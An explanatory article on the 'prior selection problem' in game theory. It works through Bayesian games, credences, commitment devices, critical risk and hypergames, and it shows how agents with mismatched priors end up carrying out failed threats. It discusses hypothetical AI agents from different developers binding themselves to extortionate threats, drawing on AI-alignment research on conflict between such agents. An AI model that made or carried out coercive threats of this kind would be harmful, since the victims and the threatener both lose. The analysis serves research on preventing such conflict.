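# The prior selection problem: how differing priors lead to threats being carried out

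## What is the prior selection problem?

The prior selection problem arises in game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It affects agents (people, states, firms or computer programs) that know little about one another and must start with a guess. If their guesses differ, they can each reason well and still end up with the outcome that all of them like least.

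The prior selection problem gets its name from a case in which one agent, the Threatener, demands money from another, the Target, and threatens some terrible act if the Target refuses. The Threatener can commit in advance to carrying out the act after a refusal, even if it no longer wants to by then. It does so because it expects the Target to believe the threat and pay, and it loses nothing if the act never has to happen. But the Target thinks the Threatener is bluffing and refuses. The Threatener then carries out the threat, and both end up worse off than if the Target had paid or the Threatener had made no threat.

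The Threatener estimated how seriously the Target would take the threat, and the Target estimated how often such threats are real. Each acted sensibly on its own estimate, but the two estimates were incompatible, and nothing guaranteed otherwise.

### Utility, prior and credence

*Bayesian Games*, a set of Princeton lecture notes by Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), describes a small dispute that illustrates most of the concepts needed to make this precise. Two players simultaneously choose whether to fight or yield. A player who yields gets 0. A player who fights gets 1 if the other yields. If both fight, the stronger gets 1 and the weaker gets −1. Player 2 knows which of them is stronger, but player 1 does not.

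The numbers are utilities, which measure how much a player values each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability. Suppose player 1 assigns a probability of 0.3 to player 2 being the stronger. A strong player 2 will fight, since fighting earns it 1 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 gets −1 if it fights too. If player 1 fights a weak player 2, it gets 1 whether player 2 yields or fights and loses. Fighting therefore has an expected utility for player 1 of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 1 = 0.4, which is more than the 0 from yielding. If player 1's prior were 0.7 instead, fighting would have an expected utility of −0.4 and player 1 would yield. Player 1 does better by fighting when its prior is below one half and by yielding when it is above.

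Player 1's 0.3 is a credence, the probability that an agent gives to a claim at a given moment. An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it had before it received new information, and Bayes' rule uses that information to update the prior to the new credence. Magazinnik's MIT course slides, *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, illustrate the rule with an alarm at a nuclear plant. Something is wrong with the reactor on 1 day in 100. The alarm sounds on 99% of those days and on 1% of the others. Over 10,000 days that makes 99 true alarms and 99 false ones, so someone who hears the alarm should have a credence of one half that something is wrong.

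A second inspector, who distrusts the builders, starts from a prior of 1 bad day in 10. Over 10,000 days, this inspector expects 990 true alarms and 90 false ones, so an alarm justifies a credence of about 92% that the day is bad. Both inspectors heard the same alarm and applied the rule correctly, but the second may evacuate the plant while the first sends for a technician. More alarms, or an inspection of the reactor, would bring their credences closer together. It is less clear whether evidence does the same for beliefs about other agents.

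### Private information and the regress of beliefs

In the dispute, player 2's strength is private information, which only player 2 knows. Game theorists call each possible state of a player's private information a type, so player 2 can be a strong type or a weak type. In the threat case, only the Threatener knows whether it is a Commitment type, which can bind itself, or a Non-Commitment type, which cannot.

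According to Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs held back the study of games with private information for years. In his example, two firms are in a price war and neither knows the other's costs. What firm 1 should charge depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs. It also depends on what firm 1 thinks firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, because firm 2's belief will affect its prices. Firm 1's belief about what firm 2 believes is called a second-order belief. Firm 1 must also consider what firm 2 thinks firm 1 believes, and so on without end.

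Harsanyi dealt with this regress by imagining a lottery before the game. Chance draws a type for every player from a single probability distribution. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the distribution. They can therefore work out what each type of each player must believe, including about the others' beliefs. If the lottery makes player 2 strong with probability 0.3, then player 2 knows that player 1's credence is 0.3, and player 1 knows that player 2 knows it.

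Agents have a common prior when they start from the same probability distribution. They can still disagree, sometimes sharply, but only because they have received different information. If their starting beliefs differ for any other reason, they have noncommon priors.

An exercise from Osborne and Rubinstein illustrates how much the common prior assumption rules out. Two traders receive private signals about the value of a good. With a common prior, it is impossible for the first trader to expect the good to be worth more than a certain price after every possible signal while the second expects it to be worth less than that price after every possible signal. Each trader's expectations, averaged over all the signals they might get, must equal the value they expected at the start, and a common prior makes that starting value the same for both. It cannot be both above and below the price. With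 different priors, the traders can hold these expectations, and they can go on wanting to bet against each other for as long as their beliefs last.

### Bayesian games and their equilibria

A Bayesian game is a game with private information. It is defined by the players, each player's possible actions and types, the utilities for every combination of actions and types, and each player's beliefs about the others' types. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do given each type they might have. For example, player 2's strategy could be "fight if strong, yield if weak".

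The usual way to predict play is to look for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each type does best given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. In symbols, the strategies $s^*$ form an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every type $t_i$ that the player may have,

$$s_i^*(t_i) \ \text{ maximises over } a_i: \quad \sum_{t_{-i}} p_i(t_{-i} \mid t_i)\; u_i\big(a_i,\, s_{-i}^*(t_{-i});\, t\big).$$

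Player $i$'s strategy must choose an action $a_i$ that maximizes its expected utility given its own type. This expected utility is a sum over every combination of types $t_{-i}$ that the other players might have. Each term is the probability $p_i$ that player $i$, knowing its own type, assigns to that combination, multiplied by the utility $u_i$ that player $i$ would get from $a_i$ if the others did what their strategies prescribe for those types.

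The dispute has exactly one equilibrium for any common prior other than one half. If the probability that player 2 is strong is below one half, player 1 chooses to fight, as does a strong player 2, while a weak player 2 yields. If it is above one half, player 1 yields and both types of player 2 choose to fight, so the weak type benefits from player 1's fear of facing the strong type. A weak player 2 avoids an actual fight in both cases.

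The subscript in $p_i$ indicates that each player can have its own beliefs. Osborne and Rubinstein also give each player a separate prior in their definition of the game, and they treat the single shared prior as an assumption Harsanyi added because he thought differences in belief should come from differences in information. Harsanyi did not think the theory required this assumption, and he extended his analysis to players whose beliefs fit no single distribution. Theorists still disagree about whether rational agents must share a prior. Some hold that those with the same information should have the same beliefs, while others, as Hanson (2006) notes, do not find the argument compelling.

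Dropping the assumption changes the outcome of the dispute. Suppose player 1's prior is 0.3, but player 2, who is weak, takes for granted that it is 0.7. Player 2 works out the equilibrium for 0.7, concludes that player 1 will yield, and fights. Player 1 works out the equilibrium for 0.3 and fights too. Player 2 then loses a fight that it would have avoided if both players had shared a prior, whether 0.3 or 0.7.

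Player 2 was ruined by a false second-order belief, a belief about what player 1 believed. Player 2 knows its own strength, so it needs a prior about that strength only to estimate what player 1 believes. If it had known that player 1's prior was 0.3, it would have yielded, however foolish it thought that number. The Threatener is in the same position, since it knows whether it has bound itself and needs only to judge what the Target thinks. Differing priors cause harm when agents are also wrong about each other's priors, which is an easy mistake for agents that assume their own prior is the natural one.

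### Where the name comes from

Jesse Clifton introduced the term in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, posted on 2 April 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Clifton (2020) considered a "multipolar" future, in which no single developer is in control and several developers, whom he calls principals, each deploy an AI agent to act for them over a long period. He asked what would guarantee that these agents reach outcomes every principal can accept, with no principal having a reason to swap its agent for another. He treated the choice of agents as a move in a game between the principals, and he found two obstacles to the guarantee.

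One of them, the equilibrium selection problem, was already familiar. Many games have more than one equilibrium, and players who each follow a different one can end up in conflict. Clifton's example is an asymmetric form of Chicken, a game in which each side can give way or press on, and disaster follows if both press on. When the same two players meet repeatedly, the threat of long punishments can sustain almost any division of the gains as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Taking strict turns would give player 1 an average of 1.75 a round and player 2 an average of 0.5. If player 2 instead pressed on in twelve rounds out of nineteen, and player 1 in the other seven, each would average about 0.9.

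Both schemes are arguably fair. But if player 1's developer has trained its agent to take turns, and player 2's developer has trained its agent on the rota, player 1's agent presses on in half of the rounds and player 2's in nearly two thirds. They must therefore crash in at least one round in eight, even before the punishments start. Each agent would have done well against a copy of itself, so a developer who tested only its own agent would not have noticed the problem.

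Two players can know everything about each other's payoffs and still fail because they have not settled which equilibrium to play. The prior selection problem remains even after they settle this. They may both accept the rule "play the Bayesian Nash equilibrium", which picks out a single equilibrium for any given prior in the dispute over fighting and yielding. But to apply the rule, they must assign a probability to player 2 being strong. If they use different probabilities, each plays its part in the equilibrium of a different game.

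Clifton thought this second obstacle was discussed less than the first. He argued that a common prior may be a useful assumption in some economic models, but that one cannot expect agents from different developers to have the same priors over private information, or even to know each other's priors, unless someone has coordinated them. Differing priors are the simplest case of a broader problem. Clifton pointed out that two agents may also disagree about which game they are in, including what moves are available and what is at stake.

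### Can anyone select a prior?

The word "selection" sounds odd here because a prior is a set of beliefs, and people do not ordinarily choose what to believe. Someone who thinks most threats are bluffs cannot decide to think otherwise just because it would be convenient, and if they could, the result would hardly seem to be a belief.

Clifton's reply starts from the point that evidence often settles little. Someone who has seen a fair coin tossed a thousand times has little room left for a personal view of its bias, but observation constrains beliefs about another agent's inner workings much more weakly. Clifton's later working paper, *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, gives the example of a person who keeps turning down unfair shares of a sum of money, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. This person may hate unfairness, or they may expect to meet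 the same partners again and want a reputation for toughness. Both explanations can predict the same refusals, and when they do, an observer who leaned towards one of them at the start will lean towards it just as much after a thousand refusals. The difference matters because only the first kind of person will also turn down an unfair offer that no one else will ever hear of. Several priors are reasonable in such a case, and the evidence does not favour any of them over the others.

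The oddity of choosing a prior mostly disappears for an agent that somebody has built. Its beliefs may just be some complicated property of a neural network, which depends on the architecture, the training data and the training method. Whoever chooses these also chooses the prior, usually without meaning to, and there is no reason to expect two developers working separately to choose the same one. If several priors fit the evidence about equally well, and a mismatch could end in disaster, a designer has a good practical reason to prefer the one that the other side's agent will also have. That reason is not evidence that the prior is true, so it applies only where the evidence leaves several priors plausible. It would not justify building an agent to believe something the evidence counts against.

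The threat case leaves several questions open. Why would a rational agent carry out a threat that has already failed? How different must two priors be for the Threatener to commit and the Target to refuse? How much does the outcome depend on the priors themselves, if the immediate cause seems to be a mistaken second-order belief? Would a common prior be enough to prevent threats from ending this way? If rational agents ought to have one anyway, why do talk and experience so often fail to produce it? Historians and economists have looked for the same mechanism in wars and failed negotiations, with mixed results. People who build agents also need to know whether they could agree on a prior beforehand and, if not, how they could limit the damage.

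## Why would a rational agent carry out a threat that has failed?

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the agent that made it. Suppose a blackmailer demands money to keep a secret, and the victim refuses. Publishing the secret will not bring in the money. It also leaves the victim with nothing to lose by going to the police, a point that an InvestSMART article on the economics of blackmail credits to the judge Richard Posner. The blackmailer would do better to drop the matter, and a victim who foresees this has little reason to pay.

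Under the definition in *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, carrying out a threat must leave the extorter worse off than dropping it or never making it would. If the extorter wanted to carry out the act anyway, announcing it would only be a warning.

### A threat as a game of two moves

Suppose the Threatener demands something worth 1 to each side, and the threatened act would cost the Target 10 and the Threatener 2. The possible outcomes have these utilities:

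| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| The Target gives in | −1 | 1 |
| The Target refuses and the Threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |
| The Target refuses and the Threatener executes the threat | −10 | −2 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and then the move before it. The Threatener moves last, after a refusal. It gets −2 from executing the threat and 0 from dropping it, so it would drop the threat. The Target can therefore expect 0 from refusing and −1 from giving in, so it refuses and the Threatener drops the threat.

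In another equilibrium, the Threatener plans to execute the threat after any refusal, and the Target gives in. Neither player could gain by changing its own strategy alone, since the plan does the Threatener no harm as long as the Target never refuses. But the Target gives in only because it expects the Threatener to do something that the Threatener would not want to do when the time came. According to Econlib, Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to rule out unreasonable equilibria. It requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points they never reach.

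In a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation describes credibility as whether one agent has reason to believe another will do what it says. Under subgame perfection, a one-off threat is not credible if the Threatener can decide again after a refusal, and rational agents never carry out such a threat.

### The chain store paradox

Selten found it surprisingly hard to justify the idea that a Threatener carries out a failed threat to impress its next Target. In his example, a chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain can either share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

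When the twentieth rival arrives, however, the chain has nobody left to frighten, so it will share that market whatever it did before. Fighting the nineteenth rival cannot change this, so the chain will share with the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier rival, so every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory, and he thought a theory of limited rationality was needed to explain what people do.

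Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, pointed out that the chain's past behavior does not change the rivals' reasoning. The twentieth rival would still be certain of a peaceful reception after watching the chain start nineteen price wars. This is only because the chain's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

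### Binding oneself in advance

Backward induction rules out carrying out the threat because the Threatener chooses again after the refusal. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how bargainers can gain by giving up such choices. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, counts Schelling's 1956 essay on bargaining among the most influential economics papers of the twentieth century.

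A commitment device removes the option of dropping the threat or penalizes it. For example, the Threatener could deposit 3 with a lawyer, who will give the money away if the Target refuses and the Threatener does not execute the threat. After a refusal, the Threatener loses 3 by dropping the threat and 2 by executing it, so it executes. Any deposit above 2 would have the same effect.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a reprint of a 1959 lecture, gives four ways to make a threat plausible. The Threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit such as the lawyer's deposit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg thought that Hitler appeared irrational because he actually was.

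If the Target can inspect the commitment device, the Threatener should rarely have to carry out its threat. The Target can see that it will lose 10 by refusing, so it pays 1, unless it has already bound itself to refuse. The Threatener is more likely to have to carry out the threat when it can bind itself but cannot prove that it has, since a Non-Commitment type can also claim to have left a deposit with a lawyer. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that AI systems may be fairly transparent to one another and able to build sophisticated commitment devices. It also notes that they lack some of the signals that evolution gave people, such as credible signs of anger.

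### Reputation with later opponents

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the common-sense strategy for the chain store can be rational if its rivals are slightly unsure of its payoffs. In their model, a monopolist faces a series of rivals. An ordinary monopolist gets $a$, a number above 1, whenever a rival stays out, 0 when it shares a market, and −1 when it fights. A rival gets 0 if it stays out, $b$ (between 0 and 1) if it enters and the monopolist shares, and $b - 1$ if it enters and the monopolist fights. The rivals assign a small prior probability to the monopolist being a strong type, which prefers fighting to sharing. Samuelson, in lecture slides on the same game, calls this strong type a commitment type.

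A weak monopolist, which dislikes fighting, now has a reason to fight. If it shared even once, it would reveal its type and every later rival would enter. Suppose there are ten rivals, $b$ is 1/2, and the prior probability of a strong monopolist is 1/10. The first seven rivals stay out, because even a weak monopolist would certainly or probably fight them to protect its profits in later markets. The eighth rival enters, because a weak monopolist has less left to protect and will fight with a probability of only 1/3. Including the strong type, the total probability of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is low enough to make entry worthwhile. If the monopolist does fight, the ninth rival uses Bayes' rule to raise its credence that the monopolist is strong to 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

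Even a tiny initial doubt can deter rivals. With a prior of one in a thousand, they stay out while more than ten markets remain, but if the prior is exactly zero, Selten's argument applies again and they all enter. The monopolist's power to threaten therefore depends on what its rivals believed about it before it acted. Kreps and Wilson assumed that every rival had the same prior and that the monopolist knew it, so the monopolist could calculate how long its reputation would deter them. An agent that has to guess its opponents' priors may fight to build a reputation that those priors rule out.

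Milgrom and Roberts showed that a different doubt can lead to similar behaviour. Their established firm loses by fighting in any single market, but its rivals suspect it might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. The firm fights early rivals because deterring later ones makes up for the immediate loss. Milgrom and Roberts mention shipping companies that used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but concede that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter anyone else.

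Milgrom also noticed, as Kreps and Wilson report, that a threat can work even if every rival knows that the monopolist is weak. A rival that is unsure whether the others know this may expect the monopolist to fight in order to hide its weakness from them, and so stay out.

In the example with the Target, executing the threat lowers the Threatener's payoff by 2. Reputation therefore justifies execution if executing brings more than two extra surrenders, each worth 1, from later Targets. Those Targets must hear about the execution, and the Threatener must care enough about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if a weak monopolist values each market at less than $1/(a+1)$ of the one before it, it shares the market with the first rival that enters. Reputation gives a Threatener no reason to execute a secret threat, or one against the last opponent it will meet.

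### Wanting to punish

Some agents would rather punish a refusal than let it pass. Kreps and Wilson suggest that their strong monopolist might simply enjoy being tough. People often behave this way when they turn down unfair offers in the ultimatum game, which Clifton uses as an example. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. The Effective Altruism Foundation equates such refusals with carrying out a threat, since people give up money to punish someone who did not offer enough. It adds that AI systems might acquire similar habits if their developers train them among other agents.

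If the Threatener gets satisfaction worth 3 from punishing a refusal, carrying out the threat gives it −2 + 3 = 1, which is better than the 0 from dropping it. Carrying out the threat is then rational, and seemed irrational only because the −2 left out this satisfaction. Unlike an agent concerned with its reputation, this Threatener would carry out the threat even if nobody else found out. But its taste for punishment helps it extract money only if the Target suspects it has that taste.

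### Rational commitment and rational execution

An agent can have good reason to commit to an act that it will later wish it could avoid. Committing is a bet on how the Target will respond. If the Threatener believes that the Target will give in with probability $g$, binding itself has an expected utility of

$$g \times 1 + (1-g) \times (-2) = 3g - 2.$$

This is better than the payoff of 0 from making no threat if $g$ is above 2/3. If $g$ is 0.9, the commitment is worth 0.7 on average, even though the Threatener expects to have to carry out the threat one time in ten. When it does have to, the commitment was still worth making given its beliefs at the time.

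One objection is that this justifies only the commitment. After the refusal, the Threatener will lose 2 and gain nothing by executing the threat, so executing is irrational, however sensible it was to commit. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes an extreme case from Ellsberg's later work on nuclear war. Ellsberg argued that if the United States or Russia launched its whole arsenal at the other, it would hardly matter whether the victim retaliated, because the nuclear winter from the first attack would starve most people in the attacking country within a year anyway.

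This objection applies only if the Threatener still has a choice after the refusal. If a device executes the threat automatically, only the Threatener's earlier decision can be rational or irrational. For a Threatener that does have a choice, executing is the better option by its own utilities if it has left a deposit of 3, has a reputation worth more than 2 to protect, or wants badly enough to punish.

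The objection does succeed against a Threatener that has merely resolved to execute its threat and is free to change its mind. Agents that keep their resolutions win more surrenders if others can recognise them, but a Target that recognises such an agent gives in before there is anything to execute. Once the Target has refused, that benefit is gone. The prospect of more surrenders is a reason to become or build an agent that keeps its resolutions, but that decision comes before the threat.

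There is a similar distinction in ethics. Finkelstein (2022) argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that a military commander can be morally permitted to threaten vastly disproportionate retaliation for an enemy's attack, even where carrying out the threat would usually be wrong. Finkelstein is concerned with moral permissibility, not the commander's interests, but here too a justification for making the threat does not automatically justify carrying it out.

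### When should the Target give in?

The Target usually cannot tell whether the Threatener has bound itself, has a reputation to protect or is bluffing. Robert Rosenthal argued that players should assign a subjective probability to every later move and reason backwards from those probabilities. The Target then needs to know how likely execution must be to make giving in the better choice.

Ellsberg's lecture used the case of a New York bank teller. In December 1958 an elderly woman passed him a note that said she would throw acid in his face, and that somebody would get shot, if he did not fill her bag with money. He could see a glass of colourless liquid on the ledge and about ninety customers in the bank, and he handed over $3,420. To illustrate Ellsberg's reasoning, Casselman gives the teller a loss of 20 for complying, 100 for resisting if she carries out the threat, and 0 for resisting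 if she does not. The expected loss from resisting is therefore 100 times the probability that she carries out the threat, which is more than the loss from complying if that probability is above 1/5.

Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. Let $q$ be the Target's credence that the Threatener will execute after a refusal. If the Target loses nothing when the Threatener drops the threat, refusing has an expected loss of $q$ times the loss from execution. The Target should give in when this is greater than the loss from giving in, which happens when $q$ is above

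$$q^* = \frac{\text{loss from giving in}}{\text{loss from execution}}.$$

The Target that stands to lose 1 or 10 has a critical risk of 1/10. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* contains an example with the same ratio. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens that if he refuses, she will press a button that destroys all his money and costs her $500. Bob's critical risk is 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1, so even if he is 85% sure that Alice is bluffing, he does better to pay.

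The last rival in Kreps and Wilson's model follows the same rule. Compared with entering unopposed, it loses $b$ if it stays out and 1 if it enters and the monopolist fights, so it stays out if its credence that the monopolist is strong is above $b$.

*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) also applies the idea to governments deciding whether to wait or to launch a nuclear attack first. A government's critical risk is the probability of an enemy strike at which it is indifferent between waiting and attacking. Ellsberg wanted the critical risk to be high, because a government with a low one might attack on an ambiguous warning. A Target with a low critical risk is also sensitive to small changes in belief. If $q^*$ is 0.1, it should refuse at a credence of 0.08 and give in at 0.12.

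A harsher threat lowers the critical risk. If execution would reduce the Target's payoff by 100 instead of 10, the Target should give in at any credence above 0.01, although it may also find the harsher threat harder to believe. A larger demand or the prospect of further demands raises the critical risk. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in to an extortionist who wants $10,000 can cost much more than $10,000 if it encourages others to make threats too. If giving in reduced the Target's payoff by an extra 2 through later demands, its critical risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Kreps and Wilson found that when a monopolist and a recurring rival both have reputations to protect, both may keep fighting at a loss while each waits for the other to give in.

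The Threatener therefore has to convince the Target that the probability of execution is above the critical risk. Binding itself makes execution certain after a refusal, but this changes the Target's credence only if the Target finds out. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art that cannot be reduced to logic, because it depends on each side's subjective estimates. If only Commitment types execute, the Target's credence in execution equals its credence that it faces a Commitment type. A Threatener that overestimates this credence may bind itself against a Target that was never going to give in.

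## How do different priors lead to a threat being carried out?

In the post that named the prior selection problem, Clifton gives a small model of a threat that ends up being carried out. One can use it to work out how far apart the two agents' estimates must be and which agent must be mistaken.

### The model

The Threatener first decides whether to make a threat. The Target then gives in or refuses, without knowing whether the Threatener is a Commitment type or a Non-Commitment type. If the Target refuses, a Commitment type carries out the threat, because it bound itself to do so when it made the threat, while a Non-Commitment type drops it.

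The two beliefs that matter are the Target's credence that it faces a Commitment type, $p_{Ta}$, and the Threatener's estimate of that credence, $p_{Th}$. The Threatener relies on this estimate, a second-order belief, because it does not know $p_{Ta}$.

The utilities can stay as they were. If the Target surrenders, it loses 1 and the Threatener gains 1. If the Threatener carries out the threat, it loses 2 and the Target loses 10. Otherwise, both get 0.

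Since only Commitment types execute, the Target gives in when $p_{Ta}$ is above its critical risk $q^*$, which is 0.1 with these numbers.

A Commitment type makes the threat if it thinks the Target will give in. To predict the Target's choice, it applies the Target's own rule, but it has to use $p_{Th}$ in place of the number it does not know. It therefore commits when $p_{Th}$ is above $q^*$. Execution requires both that the Threatener commits and that the Target refuses. Leaving aside exact ties, a Commitment type executes its threat exactly when

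$$p_{Th} > q^* > p_{Ta}.$$

Suppose the Threatener estimates the Target's credence at 0.3, but it is really 0.05. The Threatener calculates that the Target would expect to lose 0.3 × 10 = 3 by refusing and 1 by giving in. It therefore expects the Target to give in and commits itself to the threat. But the Target expects to lose only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses. The Threatener then carries out the threat, leaving itself with −2 and the Target with −10.

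The table shows what happens to a Commitment type for each combination of these two values.

| | Target's credence is 0.05 | Target's credence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener's estimate is 0.3** | The Threatener commits, the Target refuses, and the Threatener executes the threat. Target −10, Threatener −2. | The Threatener commits and the Target gives in. Target −1, Threatener 1. |
| **Threatener's estimate is 0.05** | The Threatener makes no threat. Both get 0. | The Threatener makes no threat, although it would have worked. Both get 0. |

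The Threatener executes a threat only when it overestimates the Target's credence. If it underestimates that credence, it misses a gain of 1 and the Target keeps what it would have paid.

Whether a threat is carried out depends less on the size of the error than on where the critical risk lies. If the critical risk is 0.1, estimates of 0.11 and 0.09 lead to the threat being carried out, even though they are almost the same, because they fall on either side of it. A Threatener that estimates 0.95 when the true value is 0.15 is badly wrong but still gets paid, because both values are above 0.1.

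A large error becomes more dangerous if the Threatener can choose how much to demand. A Target with a credence of 0.05, facing a loss of 10, will pay up to 0.5. If the Threatener thinks that credence is 0.3, it will expect the Target to pay up to 3. The Target will refuse any demand between 0.5 and 3, and the threat will be carried out. A Threatener that trusts its estimate will want to ask for almost 3.

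### A mistake about the other's beliefs

Knowing the other side's credence would have prevented the harm, as in the dispute over fighting and yielding. A Threatener that knew the Target's credence was 0.05 would not commit, no matter how complacent it thought the Target was. In this model, a disagreement is harmless if both sides know about it, but that is not true of every disagreement about who would win a war.

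The Target, however, did not necessarily make a mistake. If one Threatener in twenty can bind itself, the Target's credence of 0.05 is correct, and it was unlucky to meet one that can. Better knowledge on either side would have prevented the threat from being carried out. The Target would have paid if it had been able to see the commitment, and the Threatener would not have threatened it had the Target's credence been visible.

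Differing priors can mislead the Threatener if it treats its own prior as the natural one. Suppose one developer trained the Threatener among agents of which 30% could bind themselves, and another trained the Target among agents of which 5% could. The Threatener estimates the probability a stranger would assign to its being able to bind itself, and arrives at 0.3. This shortcut would work if the two had the same prior and the same information, but here it gives the wrong answer, and the Threatener can't detect the error from its own experience.

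The Threatener can make this mistake even when the priors are the same. Two agents trained in the same way might both think that 5% of strangers can bind themselves, but the Threatener might still guess that the Target's estimate is 30% because it thinks this Target is nervous. If the priors differ but the Threatener knows by how much, it doesn't make the mistake. Clifton says the danger comes from "incorrect beliefs about others' priors", which is more exact than saying it comes from the difference between priors.

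### When the Threatener is unsure

So far, the Threatener has treated its estimate of the Target's credence as certain. A more careful Threatener would spread its probability over several values that the credence might have, which Clifton calls having a higher-order prior. The Target will give in if its credence is above the critical risk, and the Threatener assigns this a probability $s$. Committing has an expected utility of $3s - 2$, as in the earlier calculation, so the Threatener commits when $s$ is above 2/3.

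The Threatener can make a mistake by relying on the average of the Target's possible credences. If the Target's credence is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.02, the average is 0.26, well above the critical risk of 0.1. But the Target will give in only half the time, and the Threatener would lose 0.5 on average by committing.

If $s$ is 0.8, committing is worth 0.4. Suppose the Threatener is well calibrated, meaning that the things it considers 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Over a hundred such encounters, it gains 80 from the Targets that give in and loses 40 by executing its threat against the twenty that refuse. The Targets lose 280 in total, 200 of it from the executions.

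The Threatener correctly expected to execute one threat in five but didn't know which Targets would refuse, so an executed threat doesn't show that it misjudged how often Targets would refuse. If every Target had the same credence and the Threatener knew what it was, $s$ would be either 0 or 1 and there would be no executions. In these hundred encounters, threats are executed because the Targets' credences differ and the Threatener can't tell which kind of Target it is facing.

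The Threatener's own losses also start to matter. They do not appear in Clifton's condition, because a Threatener that is sure of being paid does not care what execution would cost it. An unsure one does. If it gains $g$ from a surrender and loses $c$ by executing, it commits when

$$s > \frac{c}{g + c}.$$

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 2, this gives the threshold of 2/3. If the Threatener lost only 0.25 by executing the threat, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and it might commit even though it expected four in five Targets to refuse. Threats can therefore be carried out often when the Threatener loses little by executing them, even if neither side has misjudged the other.

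### What the model leaves out

The Target does not change its credence when it hears the threat, although the threat may be evidence about who is making it. The Threatener makes a single demand, which the two cannot bargain down, and it cannot prove that it is bound to carry out the threat.

The Target cannot bind itself either. If it could do so openly, a Threatener that saw this would have no reason to commit to a threat. If both bound themselves in secret, the Threatener would carry out its threat even if the Target were certain that the Threatener would do so.

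The model also assumes that the Threatener knows the Target's critical risk. Suppose both sides know that the Target's credence is 0.2. The Threatener thinks the Target would lose 10 if the threat were carried out, which gives a critical risk of 0.1, so it expects the Target to pay. In fact the Target would lose only 4, so its critical risk is 0.25 and it refuses. The Threatener's mistake is about the Target's private information rather than the Target's opinion of the Threatener, but a poorly chosen prior over Targets could produce it just as easily.

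### When the two sides see different games

In all these cases the two agents agree on the players and the available moves. Agents may disagree even about those, and Clifton refers to work on hypergames for this wider problem. Bennett (1980) developed the idea as a model of conflict in *Hypergames*. A hypergame is a collection of games, one for each player, with the players, actions and preferences as that player sees them.

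In the simplest version, each player assumes that everyone is playing the game it perceives, and only an outside analyst can see all the players' games. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) describes an example in which player 1 believes the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, while player 2 believes it is Chicken. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. In Chicken, pressing on is best only if the other gives way. Player 1's utility comes first in each pair below.

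| | Player 2 gives way | Player 2 presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gives way** | 3, 3 in both games | Prisoner's Dilemma: 1, 4. Chicken: 2, 4. |
| **Player 1 presses on** | Prisoner's Dilemma: 4, 1. Chicken: 4, 2. | Prisoner's Dilemma: 2, 2. Chicken: 1, 1. |

Player 1 presses on. Player 2 thinks player 1 is afraid of a collision, so it may press on too, hoping player 1 will give way. If player 2 does press on, they collide. Player 1 gets 2, as it expected, and player 2 gets 1, its worst result. Player 2 was wrong to think player 1 feared a collision, because player 1 prefers a collision to giving way alone.

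Player 2 might also have given way, as it does in the other equilibrium of Chicken, and the hypergame does not determine which action it will choose. According to *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), researchers originally used hypergames to analyse conflicts after they had happened. This is easier than prediction because the analyst already knows which outcome occurred.

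In a first-level hypergame, no player realises that the others see a different game, while in a second-level hypergame at least one player does. The threat with estimates of 0.3 and 0.05 is a first-level hypergame if each side assumes the other shares its estimate. If the Threatener learns the Target's estimate, the hypergame becomes second-level and the Threatener no longer commits to the threat.

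An agent can know that the other side sees things differently and still choose badly. In an example from *Subjective Rationalizability in Hypergames* (Sasaki, 2014), agent *i* correctly believes that agent *j* sees a different game, but is wrong about what that game is. Agent *i* expects *j* to choose action *z* and, under one standard method of analysis, chooses its best reply, which would earn it 1. But *j* does not know that *z* exists and chooses something else, so *i* gets 0, when another of its actions would have earned it 3. A Threatener could make the same error if it correctly suspected that its Target's prior differed from its own but adjusted its estimate in the wrong direction.

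### Differing games as differing priors

Sasaki and Kijima show how to turn any hypergame into a Bayesian game, following a method Harsanyi suggested. If one player does not know that another is taking part, the Bayesian game includes the second player, but in the first player's view that player's only action is "non-participation". If a player thinks an action is impossible, the Bayesian game includes it with a utility so low that nobody would choose it. The players' views then differ only about utilities, and each player gets one type for each view of the game.

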